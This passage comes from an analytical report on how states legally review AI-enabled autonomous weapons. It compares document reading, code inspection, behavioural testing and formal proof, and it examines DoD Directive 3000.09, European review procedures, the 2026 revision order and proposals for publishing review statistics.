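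Writing such a property down can expose a value choice before anyone proves it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note that formal methods force people to reason explicitly about a program's behaviour and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, and think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. To state the rule about people nearby, an engineer has to specify how many people, how close they must be and what counts as detecting one, and a lawyer can question each of those choices.

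An engineer who had tried to prove that the software in Uber's test car assigned a goal to every detected pedestrian would have failed at once, because it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crossing. But the proof would have succeeded if the engineer had written "every pedestrian at a crossing", which seems to be how the designers were thinking.

### Four methods compared

The table compares the four methods across the layers of choice in the imagined drone. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, because no published study has compared all four on one targeting system.

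| Layer | Reading documents | Inspecting code and data | Behavioural testing | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Gives the target types, may hide missing civilian categories | Gives the model's full list of categories | Shows which vehicles it confuses, if testers include them | Can confirm that it attacks only what the model labels as a target |
| Labels and samples | Gives little beyond the size and source of the dataset | Shows which vehicles and places are missing and how people labelled the rest | Shows the effects on the vehicles and places tested | No help |
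| Error weighting in training | Gives it only if developers reported it | Finds it in the training software | Shows the resulting balance of errors, but not the cause | Can confirm that the training software applies the stated weights |
| Decision threshold | Gives the number if the file includes it | Finds the number and the data for checking calibration | Estimates the error rates that result | Can confirm that the drone never fires below it |
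| Default under doubt | Covers the faults that designers foresaw | Finds coded defaults, but not the response to unfamiliar objects | Shows the response to the unfamiliar objects that testers try | Can confirm coded responses, such as withdrawing after a lost link |
| Limit on civilian harm | Gives the limit, or leaves it to the commander | Shows how the software counts people | Shows which people the sensors miss | Can confirm that the drone obeys the limit for people it detects |
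| Time to object | Gives speeds and delays for reviewers to combine | Finds delays and the abort procedure | Shows whether real operators react in time | Can confirm that an abort takes effect within a stated time |

Each method is more useful when reviewers have learned from another where to look. An engineer who finds no motor rickshaws in the training images can tell the testers to bring some to the trial. If the drone then attacks them, the reviewers know both the danger and its cause, and can ask for new training data instead of a general warning. But manufacturers may refuse the access that inspection requires, and then testers have to guess which vehicles are missing from the training images.

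A defence ministry that planted choices to test document readers could also use them to compare all four methods, with AuditBench as a template. It could choose 14 value choices, two for each layer in the table, and plant each one separately in seven simulated targeting systems. One altered system might have no three-wheeled vehicles in its training data, and another might count only standing people as bystanders. The ministry could mix the 98 altered systems with 98 unaltered ones to measure false alarms. Separate teams with equal budgets would examine each system, each team using only one of the four methods. Further teams would use two methods together. A team would succeed only if it identified the planted choice and said whom it put at risk.

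The people who write the file for each system could easily bias the experiment by accident, because the document readers' success would depend on what the files contain. The ministry should have engineers who don't know the study's purpose write the files to its normal procurement rules. As Sheshadri and colleagues note about human exercises, people who have seen the answers cannot take part again, so AI investigators would have to do most of the repeated searches. Lawyers and engineers could examine a sample of the same systems to show how far the results apply to human reviewers. With 98 altered systems, the ministry could estimate a success rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. It could not reliably distinguish two methods whose success rates differed by less than that.

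To include accidents of training as well, the ministry could train several copies of each system that differed only in their random seeds, and withhold images from a region no team had seen. Each team would predict which civilian vehicles in those images each copy would mistake for targets. The ministry would then run the copies on the images and compare the results with the predictions.

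## Whether states carry out reviews that could find these choices

These methods protect people only if a state applies them before it fields a weapon, and most states have never described a procedure for doing so. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties. In a 2019 count, fewer than 20 states were known to review new weapons. Even if all of them had joined the treaty, they would make up fewer than one in eight of its parties. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium describes the procedures of nine states: seven European countries, the United States and New Zealand. Australia and Israel also review weapons.

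Some states may review weapons without announcing it, so the low count does not prove that other states field weapons unexamined. States that publish a procedure may not follow it. The compendium is based on governments' answers to a questionnaire, so it records how officials describe their reviews.

Whether a state has joined the Protocol is a poor guide to whether it has a review procedure. The United States, Israel, Turkey, India, Iran and Pakistan have not joined, while Russia, China and Ukraine have. Yet the United States has published detailed rules for autonomous weapons, and most parties have published nothing. Membership matters more for how long the duty lasts, because a party cannot end its obligation to review weapons by rewriting its own policy. The American government can change its rules on autonomous weapons at any time, and in June 2026 the president ordered a revision within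 90 days.

### Four procedures compared

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The table lists them alongside three European procedures that cover weapons in general.

| Country | Who reviews | When | Technical help | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A six-member commission advises the chief of defence | As early as possible in a programme | A military doctor and a research adviser are members; the commission can consult others | Optional; the commission may use other states' results |
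| Germany | A steering group led by the defence ministry's lawyers | At the earliest possible stage, in phases if the weapon is complex | Experts from across the ministry, and outsiders on request | Continues throughout procurement |
| Netherlands | A working group investigates, a commission advises and the minister decides | When an armed service requests a review | The manufacturer, the armed forces or a scientific institute | The commission can request tests and set their requirements |
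| United States (autonomous weapons) | The armed service arranges a legal review; three senior officials approve most systems | Before formal development and again before fielding, if the system needs senior approval | A working group that includes legal, testing and AI offices | Required |

The Belgian commission's membership suits weapons whose main danger is the wound they cause. Apart from the doctor and the research adviser, its members are legal or treaty specialists. None of them has to know how to examine a set of training images, although the research adviser might, and the commission can call in academics. If it cannot meet in time, for example when troops abroad need another country's ammunition, legal advisers may decide on their own whether any use of a weapon is forbidden. That is reasonable for a rifle cartridge, but the advisers would have far more to find out in the same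 few days about a borrowed drone with a learned recognition model.

Germany's arrangement would suit changing software better. A project team supervises tests and stays for the whole life of the product, so somebody would be responsible for testing the drone again after an update. But the tests are part of procurement, and the lawyers would have to make sure the team included civilian lorries in them. Neither the Belgian nor the German account mentions decision thresholds or training data.

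Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon on the condition that it is reviewed again after a certain period, which would also suit a model that engineers retrain. They have an informal practice of telling the armed service early when a decision will be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. An outside researcher who counted only formal refusals would therefore underestimate how often the reviewers stop a weapon.

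### Getting data from a supplier or a foreign seller

A large buyer can demand a lot from a developer before signing a contract. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

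That dispute was about how the military could use a model, but a ministry could apply the same pressure to obtain training records and error weightings. The "any lawful use" rule also makes legal review more important, because once a supplier has given up its own restrictions, the main limits left are the law and the department's policies.

A smaller country that buys a finished weapon has less leverage but must still conduct its own review. The American directive leaves foreign sales to existing rules on technology security and disclosure, which govern what a foreign government may learn. A ministry that bought the imagined drone might receive a manual and a list of operating limits but never see the training images.

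A state buying the system could run its own trials. Sixty passes over civilian lorries without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below about 5%. If five buyers each ran 60 error-free passes, they could pool the 300 results and lower that limit to about 1%, provided they tested the same version of the model in comparable conditions. Belgium already allows its commission to rely on tests by other states.

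### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The armed services must arrange a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

The services must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must test any further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes changes due to machine learning in this rule. The directive requires a new senior review only when a system's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved,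 so smaller changes require new tests but no new senior review.

In addition to the legal review and the tests, senior officials must approve the system twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

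The imagined drone would need both approvals, because its operator gives it the category "military lorry", and under the directive a general class of targets is not a specific group that an operator has selected. Before development, the three officials would have to verify that the drone's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring officials to examine the value choices. An official who took the requirement seriously would ask about the threshold, the missing vehicle categories and the drone's response to unfamiliar objects.

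The timing weakens the check, because developers may not have trained the final model by then. The corresponding list for fielding has no separate item on risks to non-targets. It does require a completed legal review and tests suited to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so a diligent official could ask about those risks again. But developers could describe a cautious drone at the first approval and deliver a less cautious one at the second without violating any numerical limit in the directive.

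The directive contains no such number. It requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Its drafters added that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. They thus openly acknowledged the trade-off between wrongful strikes and missed targets, but left someone else to decide how to weigh one against the other. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so at least one official is responsible for the choice.

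In the United States, the senior officials who review a system that uses AI must check that it is consistent with the department's ethical principles as well as the law. Those principles include minimising unintended bias and keeping data sources open to audit. A British or Australian team would handle these matters under a separate ethics procedure.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Several types of weapon are exempt from senior approval but still subject to legal review and the testing rules. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment. A Patriot battery like the one that shot down the Tornado would probably qualify, so the three senior officials would not have to examine its broad definition of an anti-radiation missile.

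Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if the department does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous purely because of policy. The recognition model in such a weapon contains the same value choices under either classification. The policy lowers the risk because a person selects each target. A commander under pressure may want to use the autonomous mode that the hardware allows, but the directive forbids this without specific approval.

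The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service (2020) quotes the earlier version of the directive, under which the waiver could not remove "the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version dropped those words. Lawyers still appear to have to conduct the review after a waiver, because that duty is in a different part of the directive, which the waiver clause does not mention. But senior officials no longer appear to have to confirm that the lawyers have finished.

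### How often officials have used senior review

The United States carried out no senior reviews of autonomous weapons for at least the first eight years of Directive 3000.09. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service reported the same in December 2020 and said this was because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. After the directive was revised in 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the process still seemed to be unused, and criticized how little the Defense Department discloses.

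These statements concern only senior approval. American military lawyers have reviewed weapons since the 1970s, so a lawyer may have examined a system that did not receive a senior review.

The official explanation may be complete, but others are possible. The exemptions cover most of the autonomous weapons that existed at the time, such as missile defences. Officials may also have steered projects away from a process they did not understand. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old directive required the review without explaining how to start one, and that the 2023 version explained the procedure.

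The department has said little since. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, and the deputy secretary said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether officials have never used the review process or use it constantly in secret.

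Congress has begun to require the defence department to report on autonomous weapons. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, the secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and give the reasons. The act for 2025 added an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver. It also adds legal reviews to the matters in the annual report, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

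A committee that received these documents could learn whether the department had bypassed senior review, and for which weapon, but it would not necessarily learn what threshold the weapon used. Staff would have to ask for the threshold, as a legal reviewer would.

### Software that only proposes targets

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. A program that ranks vehicles is therefore covered if it runs on a missile launcher's own computer, but probably not if it runs on a headquarters laptop, even though it puts the same drivers at risk.

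The three European definitions would treat the laptop differently. Germany reviews any "means of warfare" that directly influences the ability to attack or defend, which would very likely include the program. The Dutch commission reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, so its members could argue for or against reviewing the program. Belgium's single definition of weapons and means of warfare covers things designed to put people or equipment out of action, so the program would qualify only if officials saw it as part of a larger weapon system.

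The American approach has a practical justification. A person still decides on each attack and must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever the software recommends. A definition that covered everything useful for targeting could also overload lawyers with reviews of maps, radios and translation programs. Buchan's definition of a "means of warfare" avoids this problem by excluding software that only maps terrain.

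The justification also assumes that the person really decides, so it is weak when an officer approves names from a list in about 20 seconds each, as one anonymous officer said happened with Lavender. Most of the selection has then happened before the officer looks at the screen, and the cut-off that produced the list deserves at least as much legal attention as the bomb.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, so Article 36's phrase "means of warfare" does not oblige it to widen its reviews. Some American researchers want a similar result for other reasons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military tasks, not autonomy as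 such. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System platform. A rule whose first test is whether the machine fires by itself would miss much of that activity.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. The secretary must then review it every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. These aims would conflict if the revision removed trials rather than duplicate paperwork.

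One clause in the memorandum could help legal reviewers directly. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not then replace the drone's recognition model without telling the ministry, leaving it with an approval for software it no longer uses. The memorandum does not give reviewers a similar right to see the training data.

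A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth, questioning whether anyone could properly analyse the risks of a new policy in so short a time (Gallego, 2026). Weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians, and an allied government might respond by closing its bases to American forces. An enemy could even provoke such an attack by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

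Gallego asked six questions, none of them about legal review, and wanted answers by 26 June. The questions covered friendly fire, foreign manipulation and whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working to prevent civilian harm. Two also covered decision-support systems, which the directive leaves out.

A short deadline does not necessarily produce a bad policy, and the department may have had changes ready. The objection is more convincing for testing, because 90 days is little time to find out whether faster trials miss failures that the old ones caught.

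The update was due by 3 September 2026, and in late July Tan described it as still pending. It is unconfirmed whether the department met the deadline or what it changed, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply. The most important parts of a revised text to compare with the 2023 version are the check on risks to non-targets, the rule on testing every change, the exemptions, and the exclusion of software that is not a weapon system.

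The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, finished in June, would write the existing review process into law so that the secretary could not change it alone. It would also require autonomous systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reviewers could use these records to compare a weapon's behaviour in the field with its behaviour in trials. The department would have to follow these provisions only if Congress passed them.

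The draft would also give more work to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the 2023 directive, the office approves test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether autonomous weapons under its oversight have met the standards, and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. The Pentagon shrank the office in 2025, and its 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by another two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress has the final say.

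The armed services would still have to test their weapons if the office lost that money. But they also want the weapons, and fewer outsiders would check whether the trials had included smoke, towns and civilian lorries. A legal reviewer who relies on a test report depends on somebody having made that check.

### The case for secrecy, and what outsiders would need

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. Dutch officials restrict access to their opinions because these contain operational details and manufacturers' proprietary information. An enemy could use a published list of the drone's blind spots to disguise its lorries. Gallego's concern about deliberate provocation is another reason for secrecy, since a hostile state that knew which civilian vehicles confuse the drone could send some into its path. Lawyers may also write more frankly about a weapon's faults if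 they don't expect their advice to be published.

These arguments justify withholding thresholds, test tables and known weaknesses, but not how many reviews a state conducts or whether its lawyers had access to the training data. Belgium's reviews are not classified, yet only officials who need them for their work can read them.

Outsiders could judge the quality of reviews much better if each state published, once a year:

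- how many systems it reviewed, and how many of them relied on learned behaviour
- how many it approved, restricted or refused, and how many requests the armed services withdrew
- how often the reviewers received the decision threshold, the training records and error rates for separate conditions
- who ran the tests, and whether the reviewers chose any of the cases
- how many software updates led to new tests or a new legal review
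- how many waivers it granted.

The figures on outcomes would mean little without the other figures. A commission that approved fifty systems and refused none could be careless, or it could, like the Dutch commission, persuade the armed services to drop bad proposals early. A record of what evidence the reviewers obtained is less ambiguous. If they saw the training records for only two of the fifty systems, they probably missed choices that appear only in those records.

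To check details that must stay secret, a state could let a few outsiders with security clearance read a random sample of files. Parliamentary committees in several countries already oversee intelligence agencies in a similar way. The outsiders could check whether each file identified the people the weapon endangered, and publish general findings without naming the weapon.

A ministry could also have engineers hide value choices in the files of invented weapons, test whether its reviewers find them, and publish the results. If the reviewers found 21 of 30, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%, because the sample is so small. The public would still learn more about the reviewers' ability than any state has disclosed so far, and an enemy would learn nothing about a real weapon.
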